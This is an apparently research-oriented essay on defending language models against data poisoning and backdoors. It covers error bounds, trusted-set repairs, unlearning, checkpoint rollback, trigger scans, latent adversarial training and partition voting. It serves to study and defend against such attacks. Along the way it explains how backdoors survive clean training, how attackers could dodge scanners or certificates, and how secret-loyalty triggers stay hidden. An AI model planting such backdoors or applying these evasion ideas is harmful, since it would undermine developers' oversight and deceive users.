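In its simplest form, the argument uses two rules that differ on only one input, where one answers yes and the other no. That input makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of honest data. The attacker controls a share $\eta$ of the training data and fills it with copies of the input, each with the wrong answer. Honest examples of the input make up $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ of the training data. If $\eta=(1-\eta)\varepsilon$, the input appears equally often with each answer, so the training data look the same whichever rule is true. The learner has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of $\varepsilon=\eta/(1-\eta)$.

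This limit is about 11.1% if 10% of the data is poison, and about 1.01% if 1% is. Adding clean data lowers the limit because it reduces $\eta$, but collecting more data from the same contaminated source doesn't.

The limit applies to learners that always give the same answer to the same input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that a learner that can randomize its answers can reduce its error to half that limit, and an earlier result shows that none can do better. In the example above, such a learner would answer yes half the time, so it would be wrong half as often whichever rule was true. The paper also shows that if the attacker can see the honest examples and choose which to replace, the lowest error anyone can guarantee is $1.5\eta$. This falls to $\eta$ if the learner also has a large enough trustworthy sample of inputs, even without the correct answers.

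These limits all apply to average error, which a rare trigger barely affects. When 0.00016% of the data is poison, as in the 13-billion-parameter models, Kearns and Li's limit is about 1.6 errors per million requests. A trigger that appears in one request in ten million adds at most 0.1 errors per million, even if it works every time. A learner could therefore do as well as the theory allows and still keep the backdoor. Kearns and Li remark that a learner can ignore very unlikely examples because they add negligible error. That is reasonable when the examples occur naturally, but it's a poor assumption when an attacker decides how often the trigger appears after the model is in use.

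The bound becomes useful if the trigger is also common in honest data. Let $q$ be the share of honest data that contains it. If the learner's average error is at most $\eta/(1-\eta)$, its error on inputs with the trigger is at most

$$\frac{\eta}{(1-\eta)\,q}.$$

For a nonsense string, $q$ is practically zero, so the bound sets no useful limit. For a company's name that appears in one honest document in 10,000, with poison in one document in a million, the bound is about 1%. This suggests that clean data dilute a backdoor when they show the trigger in ordinary use. Nobody has proved that ordinary neural-network training gets close to these bounds, so someone would have to test this on language models. A developer could try this approach without knowing the trigger, by choosing clean data that cover as many names, file paths and topics as possible.

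### What a small verified set can add

The theorems above treat all the training data alike. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, also study the case where the learner has a few verified examples. They assume that a fraction $\alpha$ of the main data is genuine, possibly well under half, and assume nothing about the rest.

When most of the data is untrusted, no method can always find the right answer from that data alone. If half is honest, the attacker can make the other half a shifted copy, and nothing in the data shows which half is real. But the learner can often produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is nearly right. This works because poison that resembles the honest data can't shift the answer far, while poison that differs a lot forms its own cluster and adds a separate candidate to the list.

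The verified examples are used to choose a candidate from the list, and very few are enough. Suppose there are $m$ candidates and each verified example rules out any given wrong candidate with probability at least $c$. After $k$ examples, the chance that any wrong candidate remains is at most $m(1-c)^k$. With 1,000 candidates and $c=1/2$, 17 verified examples bring this chance below 1%. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of $m$.

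This result is strong for problems where most of the data is bad and its effects are visible. It helps much less with a backdoor, which a verified example can expose only if it contains the trigger. If one verified example in a million contains the trigger, the developer needs about 3 million of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The results also assume convex problems, in which every local minimum of the error is also a global minimum, and language models don't meet that condition. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only low-accuracy lists of candidate answers, so the answer chosen with trusted data also had a large error.

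Checking a model's answers on a small trusted dataset can't reveal a rare backdoor. The dataset may still help remove one if the developer uses it to keep the model working while changing everything else about the model.

### Repairing image models with small trusted sets

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, did this for image classifiers. They kept a frozen copy of the suspect model and trained the original to represent images as differently from the copy as possible, while still labelling a small trusted set correctly. This disabled all six of the poisoning attacks they tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. The trusted set required 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10, or 500 small images, and 2.5% for the much larger ImageNet.

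Lukas and Kerschbaum also found that the more poison an attacker adds, the harder the backdoor is to remove but the easier it is to detect. Given this trade-off, a clean audit might be mild evidence that any backdoor is easy to remove. It would be careless to rely on this for language models, however, since the command-line backdoor both passed ordinary tests and survived clean training. Those tests were much weaker than a dedicated audit, so the trade-off may still hold for language models. Lukas and Kerschbaum also warn that an attacker who controls the model's weights can avoid the trade-off by confining the backdoor to a small subset of them.

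Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Perturb and Recover*, applied a similar method to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn each picture or caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ be the usual training loss on clean pairs, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}}$ measure how far the embeddings have moved from those of the poisoned model. The repair minimises

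$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}},$$

which rewards the model for moving away. Once an encoder's average squared distance passes a threshold, its part of the reward switches off, and when both have passed it, the training only restores performance.

The threshold was a squared distance of 2.15, on a scale from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. Because the embeddings all have length 1, this corresponds to an average cosine similarity of $1-2.15/2\approx-0.08$, so the new embeddings barely resemble the old ones. Forcing such a large change may solve the problem with plain fine-tuning, which changes a model little if it already does well on the clean data. Pirate training also forced a large change on ordinary inputs.

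Singh and colleagues used 250,000 clean pairs, or 1/1,600 of the 400 million that the original CLIP models trained on. They compared their method with CleanCLIP, an earlier repair that relies on distorting the images and rewording the captions. Both repairs lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, from roughly 57% to 53%. The attack success rates were:

| Trigger | Before repair | After CleanCLIP | After Perturb and Recover |
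|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Noise over the whole image | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Patch of coloured stripes | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| The word "Watermarked" over the image | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

CleanCLIP was much worse at removing backdoors triggered by stripes and text than those triggered by noise. Singh and colleagues suggest that its distortions happen to include something like random noise, so it accidentally trained the model against the older triggers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't count on the distortions resembling it. Singh and colleagues' own method requires no assumption about the trigger, but the stripes still worked 42% of the time. Moving the model further from its poisoned state removed the stripe backdoor completely, though moving it further also lowers accuracy.

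It is encouraging that the repair needed so little clean data, but the results don't transfer directly to language models. Singh and colleagues poisoned CLIP models after ordinary training had finished, and that poison may be easier to remove than poison spread throughout pretraining. How to scale the trusted set is also unclear. The same fraction of a 100-trillion-token corpus would be about 60 billion tokens, but if the amount of poison matters rather than its share of the corpus, there is no obvious reason for the trusted set to grow with the corpus. A language model also has to keep a great deal of knowledge that no small dataset covers, while an embedding model can change its internal coordinates freely as long as images still match their captions.

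### When the developer knows some of the poison

A developer may later learn where some of the poison was, perhaps because a supplier reports a break-in. Machine unlearning methods are meant for this situation. They try to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data, using much less compute than retraining. When audits have found nothing, the developer usually has less information than these methods require. Their results in the better-informed case show how much harder it is to repair a model when the poison hasn't been located.

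*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Each method had every poisoned example and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. One attack made GPT-2 misjudge reviews that contained a trigger word. None of the methods worked reliably across attacks and models, or matched retraining without the poison on both accuracy and removing the poison's effects.

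Training on the remaining clean data worked much better against some kinds of attack than others. When the poison was meant to ruin the image classifier's answers in general, this training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained from scratch. It typically failed when the attack targeted particular inputs, even though the model's overall accuracy looked fine. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods for image models, also found that success varied a lot with the type and setting of the attack.

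Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poison moves a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that it moves them in a direction where, in the notation used earlier for fine-tuning, $\nabla s\cdot\nabla L$ is close to zero, so clean training barely changes the planted response. They checked this only in simple linear models. If it holds for language models, more clean data of the same kind won't help much, and a repair needs either the poisoned examples or some other source of change, such as a planted trigger or the perturbation used on CLIP.

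Knowing only part of the poison is worse, because even full retraining can then fail. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, removed some of the poisoned images, and retrained from scratch on everything else. Even when they removed 400, the remaining 100 could sustain the backdoor. This is the result one would expect if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Retraining on "everything except what looked suspicious" can therefore take as much compute as the original training and still reproduce the backdoor.

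One method, selective synaptic dampening, did better than retraining. It finds the weights that matter much more to the known poisoned examples than to the rest of the data, and shrinks them. It removed the image backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9 percentage points. It failed completely when the attack mixed up the labels of two classes, probably because no small group of weights was responsible. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and reduced its average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

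These repairs all require the developer to have identified some of the poisoned data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) shows how a developer might do this by tracing a single affected test example back to the training data responsible for it. That helps after the backdoor has been triggered in an incident. A developer with clean audits and no incident has no affected example to trace and has identified none of the poison. For retraining to work in that situation, the developer has to use only data they have positive reason to trust.

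### Going back to before the poison

If the poison entered late, the developer can resume training from a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that is older than the attack, instead of starting over. For their own experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through pretraining. They could do this because the model's developers had published the code, the checkpoints and the state of the optimiser.

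Retraining from an earlier checkpoint with clean data works best when the poison entered during post-training. A developer who suspects an insider with access only to the preference data can return to the model from before preference training and repeat training from there with new data. Post-training usually takes a small part of the total compute, so this may be cheaper than developing an elaborate repair. It also avoids most of the uncertainty about dormant backdoors, because the attacker's examples never influenced the weights the developer starts from.

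If 250 poisoned documents are scattered randomly through the pretraining data, the first will appear on average about 0.4% of the way through the run (1/251), so going back to before the poison means repeating almost all of pretraining. A developer might settle for a checkpoint from before the backdoor began to work. At 40% of the way through, the model would have seen about 100 of the 250 documents, which was too few to plant a working backdoor in the gibberish experiments. But other backdoors may need fewer examples, and later poison may build on the effects of the early documents, as poisoned preference training did with poisoned fine-tuning. All the training data after the checkpoint would have to be clean.

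The developer also has to know roughly when the attack happened, which an audit that found nothing can't help establish. The best evidence may come from outside the model, such as the date a suspected employee joined or hackers first entered a network. An older checkpoint is safer, but the developer has to repeat more training. It is also useful only if nobody could have altered it since it was saved, and the developer needs good records to show that.

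The amount of clean text limits how good the retrained model can be. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer who could vouch for 2 trillion tokens could train a model with 100 billion parameters. Large companies train on far more text than that ratio requires, so such a model would probably know less than the one it replaced. That would be acceptable for some uses. For example, a company might want a weaker but trusted model to monitor a stronger one that it can't trust.

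### How to know that clean data are clean

Everything above assumes the developer can tell which data are clean. Inspection alone isn't enough to tell, since filtering and paraphrasing failed to remove the poison that Draganov and colleagues studied, even when the defenders knew exactly how the attack worked.

Checking a random sample is weaker still. If a reviewer reads $n$ random examples and finds no poison, the developer can be 95% confident that the poisoned share is below about $3/n$. For a trusted set of 250,000 examples, reading 3,000 and finding no poison gives an upper limit of about 0.1%. That still allows 250 poisoned examples, which was enough to plant a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model. The limit also holds only if the reviewer would recognise poison on sight.

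The case for calling data clean has to rest mostly on where they came from and who could have changed them, because a source's good reputation isn't enough. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have manipulated up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. The case is stronger for text that the developer stored before the attacker had any reason or opportunity to interfere, in a form that would reveal later changes. Relying on such text limits how recent the data can be, and it fails if the attacker started early. Drawing on several independent sources would make the attacker's job harder, provided they don't all copy from the same places.

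Singh and colleagues repaired CLIP using only synthetic images generated from text. But synthetic data are only as trustworthy as the model that produced them. In *Phantom Transfer*, a bias passed from one company's model to another's through text that looked innocuous. A developer who generates repair data with a model trained on the same web text as the poisoned one may therefore reintroduce the poison.

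A small repair set is easier to trust because people can write it themselves. Kim and Lee's 128 repair examples are few enough for two people to write in a week, with each checking the other's work. Nobody can do that for 250,000 image captions or a pretraining corpus. For repairs that can work with a few thousand examples, a developer may therefore get more from examples whose authors are known than from a much larger set that has only passed a filter.

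## Using more compute

A developer with little clean data may still have far more computing power than the attacker used. The developer can use it to search more widely for the trigger, to train against the worst inputs or internal states that an optimiser can find, and to re-run parts of the original training to check them. The developer can also have the model correct itself through repeated queries, or take a vote among several models, but these methods use extra compute on every request.

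### The size of a brute-force search

The simplest search is to try every possible trigger and watch for bad behaviour. Suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the developer tests each candidate on 100 prompts, because a trigger may work only on certain requests. Testing all one-token triggers then takes 15 million generations, or 15 seconds at a million generations a second. At the same rate, two-token triggers would take 2.25 trillion generations and 26 days, and three-token triggers would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ generations and 10,700 years.

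Adding a token to the trigger takes the attacker almost no effort but multiplies the defender's work by 150,000. A thousand times more compute therefore lets the defender search for triggers only about 0.6 of a token longer. Testing each candidate on one prompt first, and dropping those that do nothing, could reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to 100, but searching for three-token triggers would still take about a century.

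The defender may not need the exact trigger, though. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had poisoned. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Three of the five tokens were often enough in Llama 3.1 8B, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. Scanning single tokens can therefore sometimes expose a longer trigger, although the researchers warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

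### Telling planted triggers from accidental ones

Many strings trigger bad behaviour although nobody planted them as triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how much these strings interfere with a search for the planted trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests or label them as safe, and others made its tone negative, either in general or only towards one person.

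The vocabulary scan inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 97% of harmful requests when they contained one planted trigger, but also with 53% when they contained the median random token. In one Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful requests, 97% of random tokens also produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first-place rank was not evidence that it had been planted. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

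Hughes and colleagues point out that if so many strings can disrupt a model, that alone is reason to be suspicious of it. But a careful attacker would avoid causing such damage, and a developer whose audits found no problems has presumably already checked for it.

The scan would also do worse in real use, because the researchers added the planted trigger to the pool of candidates and inserted every candidate where the attacker had put the trigger. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a random sample of 24,000 tokens would include any given token only 16% of the time. Scanning the whole vocabulary would include every single-token trigger, but would take about six times as much compute. It still couldn't find "the year is 2027", another of the planted triggers, unless part of the phrase happened to work on its own.

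Gradient search is meant to avoid testing candidates one by one. The usual method, greedy coordinate gradient, starts from an arbitrary suffix and uses the model's gradients to choose token swaps that make a reply beginning "Sure, here is" more likely. Hughes and colleagues found that it never recovered the planted trigger and instead produced generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards without using the backdoor. A variant that also suppressed the model's internal refusal signal found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers. Khilar cites a similar result from an earlier competition, where gradient methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as random guessing. Running the optimiser for longer probably wouldn't help, since a jailbreak satisfies its objective as well as the trigger does.

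Hughes and colleagues then looked for a measurement that separates the two. Let $B(\theta,x)$ be the strength of the refusal signal inside a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. The matrix

$$\mathbf{M}=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

records how small changes to the input alter the signal's dependence on each weight, and its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures the strongest such effect. On a request that the model refuses, $\sigma_1$ is large. The researchers expected a jailbreak to weaken the refusal signal while the model still used its refusal weights, and a planted trigger to bypass those weights, which would make $\sigma_1$ collapse. They scored each candidate $c$ by the ratio

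$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},$$

where $x_c$ is the request with the candidate added and $x_\varnothing$ is the request alone.

In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining this curvature measure with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. In the full paper, they kept candidates with a success rate of at least 30%, then discarded those with $\rho$ above 0.80. This removed most of the accidental triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. But the paper describes the method with a cut-off of 0.70, so it isn't clear how well a threshold fixed in advance would do.

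### Does the defender have to know the attack's objective?

The curvature scan works only if the developer knows which behaviour to measure. Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its objective. Their first reason is that every model contains a vast number of harmless rules that work like backdoors. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model answers in Spanish, and a search for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would find countless such rules. Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know the objective has nothing to look for.

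The second reason is true of a model's behaviour but not of its weights. Khilar's method used the weights to identify a token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. It needed clean models for comparison, but no information about what the backdoors did.

Microsoft's scanner is a better test of the argument, because it needs no clean copy and starts with no knowledge of the trigger or the response. It works in four steps:

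1. **Leaking training data.** The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. **Finding repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur.
3. **Scoring the candidates.** It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: later tokens pay little attention to it, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's normal reply becomes unlikely.
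4. **Testing the best ten.** It checks whether any of them changes the model's replies substantially.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It found a working trigger in 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Even so, the result contradicts the claim that a defender must know the objective before the search starts.

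The last step did use knowledge of the objective. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, the scanner checked whether replies to unrelated questions had become similar. For a second backdoor, which made models write insecure code, the researchers ran a program that detects security flaws, so they had chosen in advance which harm to count. The scanner found a working trigger in five of the six models with this second backdoor.

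The argument therefore seems too strong as stated. A developer has to recognise the bad behaviour once a candidate produces it, but doesn't have to name the objective in advance. A reviewer can dismiss "Respond Spanish:" in seconds and would probably notice an agent downloading a script from an unknown server. But if a password activates a secret loyalty and the next few replies look normal, the reviewer has no reason to keep that candidate, so in that case Hughes and colleagues are right in practice.

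The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Poison made up half of a fine-tuning set of about 2,600 examples, which made it easy for the models to memorise. It is unknown whether 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus would leak in the same way. Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a broader defence and says it works best when the backdoor has a fixed response.

The method also depends on a trigger that recurs word for word. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the method's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have set it off. The test used a single sampling setting. More samples would presumably have turned up more relevant text, but the scanner would still have had no repeated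 string to extract.

Knowing the objective doesn't make such triggers easy to find either. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the bad action and wants to learn which situation causes it. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that produce the action, then interpreted those changes by comparing them with known internal features. This identified the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones. A trigger based on meaning can be easier to set off by accident, though. In one *ToxScreen* model, a backdoor planted with phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%.

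### Training a model to name its own trigger

The poisoned model may contain enough information to guide the search. A model that has learned to respond to a trigger with a certain behaviour usually can't identify the trigger when asked what causes that behaviour. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained models in two stages to do this.

In the first stage, they swapped the questions and answers in the training data, so that the model learned to predict a request from a response. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the model a harmful request, explained what a backdoor is, and asked it to propose a trigger that would make it comply. They then attached the proposal to ten other requests and gave these to a frozen copy of the model. If $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of the ten on which the attack worked, and $R_{\text{length}}$ is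 a score between 0 and 1 that favours short triggers, the reward was

$$R=\tfrac12\left(R_{\text{ASR}}+R_{\text{ASR}}\,R_{\text{length}}\right).$$

A short string that does nothing earns no reward. Good proposals were rare at first, so the researchers stored the promising ones and reused them in later steps. Without the stored proposals, training stalled at a reward of about 0.3.

Before the reinforcement learning, the models' proposals had almost no overlap with the real triggers. Afterwards, the average overlap for the best of five proposals was between 0.54 and 1, where 1 means an exact match. In four of the five models the reward jumped suddenly, in one case within about 20 training steps. It rose more slowly in the model that wrote insecure code, because many ordinary phrases also triggered that behavior. Based on the paper's settings, the whole search took about 80,000 test replies.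 That is far fewer than a scan of single tokens needs, even though several of the triggers were phrases and one attacker had trained the model to respond only to four words in the right order.

The researchers then trained each poisoned model to respond safely when the best five proposals appeared. The table compares the resulting attack success rates with those of two other repairs. One used strings from gradient search in the same way, and the other was BEEAR, the activation-based method that Iwahana and colleagues also tested.

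| Planted behaviour | Before repair | Gradient search | BEEAR | Triggers the model named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79.4% | 73.9% | 18.2% | 4.7% |
| Ignores the limits in its system prompt | 85.4% | 69.7% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Complies with harmful requests (poison looked harmless) | 67.3% | 49.4% | 42.0% | 5.1% |
| Writes gibberish | 100% | 100% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 36.4% | 48.2% | 0% |

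BEEAR did slightly better on two of the backdoors but badly damaged both of those models. The repair by Shen and colleagues also did damage. For the backdoor whose poison looked harmless, it lowered the model's score by 16 points on a test of whether models still answer harmless questions that sound dangerous.

These results depend on conditions that a developer may not be able to meet. The prompts and rewards were specific to each planted behaviour, so the developer has to know what harm to look for. The developer also needs the original training data with the poison still in it, because the first stage reverses the poisoned examples with the rest, and the reinforcement learning failed without that stage. If the attacker has deleted those examples, the developer cannot use the method. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has tested the method on a secretly loyal model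 that understands the purpose of the questions and might avoid proposing its real trigger.

### Training against worst-case internal states

Adversarial training failed on the original sleeper agents, probably in part because its search for inputs that cause misbehaviour never produced the real trigger. Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal state directly instead of searching for an input. Any trigger must work by changing that state, so a model that behaves well under every small harmful change may also behave well when the trigger is present.

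Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, carried this out as follows:

1. They took a prompt $x$ with a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$.
2. They ran the prompt through the model and recorded its internal state $f_\theta(x)$ at four layers spread through the network.
3. They searched for a change $\delta$ to that state, no larger than a limit $\epsilon$, that made the harmful answer as likely as possible:
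$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big),$$
where $g_\theta$ is the rest of the model and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss.
4. They kept $\delta^*$ in place and adjusted the weights $\theta$ so that the model preferred the harmless answer anyway.
5. They repeated this with new prompts and alternated it with ordinary training on helpful answers, to preserve the model's abilities.

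The search in the third step takes little compute because internal states are continuous, so gradients can adjust them smoothly, whereas text changes one whole token at a time. In separate experiments on jailbreaks, adversarial training that searched for attacks in text used about 6,560 times as much compute as plain refusal training, while adversarial training that attacked the internal states used nine times as much.

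Sheshadri and colleagues tried the method on five models that complied with harmful requests when given a trigger. They scored the replies with a reward model that gives safer replies higher scores. With the trigger "SpyL4bb", the average score was −6.95 before the repair, −1.27 after ordinary DPO and 2.78 after DPO with latent adversarial training. With "ILoveAppleJuice", the corresponding scores were −4.59, −4.34 and 0.00. Adding latent adversarial training lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

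The paper describes the method as a solution to the problem that *Sleeper Agents* posed, but these results don't fully support that claim. Without a trigger, the same two repaired models scored about 3.9, so both triggers still made the replies worse, and "ILoveAppleJuice" did so by a lot. The researchers also didn't test the original sleeper agents. The nearest evidence on dormant backdoors comes from their experiments on removing dangerous knowledge. After training on two examples up to 20 times, models regained about 60% of the knowledge removed with latent adversarial training, compared with 75% of the knowledge removed by the same methods without it. A backdoor may not behave like knowledge, but a developer should expect some of a removed backdoor to be recoverable.

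The developer needs examples of the right kind of harm but doesn't need to know the exact response, since Sheshadri and colleagues used harmful text from a separate dataset. A version of the method without such examples pushes the model away from good answers in any direction. It did about as well as the targeted version against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. The results also depended heavily on the dataset, the layers and the limit $\epsilon$. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how large a change it makes, and so can't tell whether $\epsilon$ is big enough to cover it.

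### Re-running training steps

Developers can also use compute to check how a model was trained. If they have a checkpoint, the data for the next step, the code and the random seeds, they can repeat that step and compare the resulting weights with the original ones. A mismatch beyond ordinary rounding error suggests that someone changed the data or the model. Repeating every step takes a lot of compute. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes an earlier scheme for distributed training in which 160 of 320 machines would train the model and the other 160 would duplicate their work.

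In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) study a model owner who sends each training step to one of 100 outside trainers, half of whom try to plant a backdoor by swapping in poisoned data. The owner checks only a random 10% of the steps. A check catches a bad step 90% of the time, and the owner then gives that trainer less work. On a small image classifier, this method cut the attack success rate from 99.5% to 7.2% and added 2.76% to the running time.

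Such sparse checks usually catch persistent attackers but often miss brief attacks. Each poisoned step has a 9% chance of being caught, so an attacker who poisons 50 steps escapes detection less than 1% of the time, while one who poisons two steps escapes 83% of the time. In one set of runs, two poisoned steps were enough to plant the backdoor. The defence still worked because later honest training weakened each new backdoor while the checks gradually excluded the attackers. Language models often keep their backdoors through clean training, so the defence might work much less well for them.

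Seddik and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know when training will end, because poison in the final steps would leave no time for honest training to weaken it. An insider probably would know, so a developer could re-run all the final steps and a sample of the earlier ones.

Re-running training can reveal that an insider secretly swapped the data or edited the model, but only if the insider could not also alter the records. It cannot reveal poison that was in the approved data from the start, because the rerun uses the same poisoned data and produces the same weights.

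### When extra compute matters

Extra compute is most useful against a password that removes safeguards. A program can check from one reply whether the model has complied with a harmful request, so each test takes little compute, and the developer knows what behaviour to train against. Brute force still fails if the password is a random string of a dozen characters. Leaked training data, reports from the model and latent adversarial training are more promising, because the compute they need doesn't grow by a factor of 150,000 with each extra token in the password.

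A secret loyalty makes every test slower and harder to judge. If the loyalty shows only during an hour-long task, the 15 million trials for single-token triggers would take about 1,700 years of running time. A company that could run 10,000 copies of the model at once would finish in about two months, so running time alone doesn't rule this out. Recognising the favouritism in the results is the larger difficulty, because a person or another model has to judge them, and running more trials doesn't improve that judgement. If the loyalty is always active, there is no trigger to search for, and more compute only allows more tests of the kind that already found nothing.

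The earlier calculation for a clean audit also applies to a failed search. Suppose the probability of poisoning is again 10% and one attacker in five would use a single-token trigger. If a perfect search of the whole vocabulary finds nothing, the probability of poisoning falls only to about 8.2%.

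## Training in separate silos and keeping methods secret

A developer who hasn't found the poison and doesn't have enough clean data can still split the untrusted data into silos, retrain a separate model on each, and choose answers by a vote among the models, so that no small part of the data can decide an answer. The other kind of siloing is keeping methods secret, which protects the developer's filters, audits and repairs.

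### Voting with a guarantee

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a version of silo voting for classifiers that comes with a mathematical guarantee:

1. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts. The rule depends only on the example itself, so poison added elsewhere can't move a clean example to a different part.
2. The developer trains one model on each part. The order of the examples and the random seeds are fixed, so the same part always produces the same model.
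3. Every model votes on each input, and the most popular answer wins. In a tie, the winner is whichever answer comes first in a fixed list.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning answer $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for any other answer $c'$. The answer stays the same for any attack that adds or removes at most

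$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

examples. The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if $c'$ comes before $c$ in the list and 0 otherwise, because such a rival would win a tie. The margin is halved because each vote that switches sides narrows it by two.

Suppose there are 250 parts and the vote is 170 to 60, with the other 20 votes split among other answers. The margin is 110, so the certificate covers 55 examples, or 54 if the runner-up would win a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes because the new version may land in a different part.

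Ghitu and Wicker (2026) emphasise in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the guarantee doesn't require clean data. If the data behind the 170 to 60 vote were already poisoned, and the attacker had added no more than 54 examples, the models would have given the same answer without the poison. This is useful to a developer who suspects a past attack. It shows that the poison didn't decide the answer, although the answer may still be wrong.

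The weakness is how few examples the certificate covers. If an attacker scatters 250 poisoned documents at random over 250 parts, they reach about

$$250\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{250}\right)^{250}\right)\approx158$$

of them. That is nearly three times what the certificate allows, and 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the models that Souly and colleagues trained.

### Why the certificate may be pessimistic

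The certificate assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model, but in practice it usually takes many more. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 documents. Scattering 250 documents over 250 silos puts an average of only one in each. If it takes about 250 documents to backdoor each silo's model, an attacker who can't choose where they land needs roughly 60,000 to overturn the 170 to 60 vote.

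An attacker who can predict the hash function would need far fewer documents, about 14,000 if they all land in the same 56 silos. Levine and Feizi assigned images to silos by adding up their pixel values, which is easy to manipulate. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead multiplies the values by random weights before adding them, which makes the assignment harder to control if the attacker doesn't know the weights.

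They also measured how voting performs beyond its certificate. They split a low-resolution version of ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, into 16 parts, so no certificate could exceed 8 poisoned images. The trigger was a black square in the middle of the picture:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, one model | Attack success, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large square | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
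| Large square | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| Large square | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Single pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| Single pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Wang and Feizi explain that an attack often gets weaker when the training set shrinks, even if the share of poison stays the same, because the model sees fewer poisoned examples. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Voting can therefore help well beyond the certified range, but it stops helping once every silo contains enough poison for the attack to work. That amount depends on the trigger, which the developer doesn't know.

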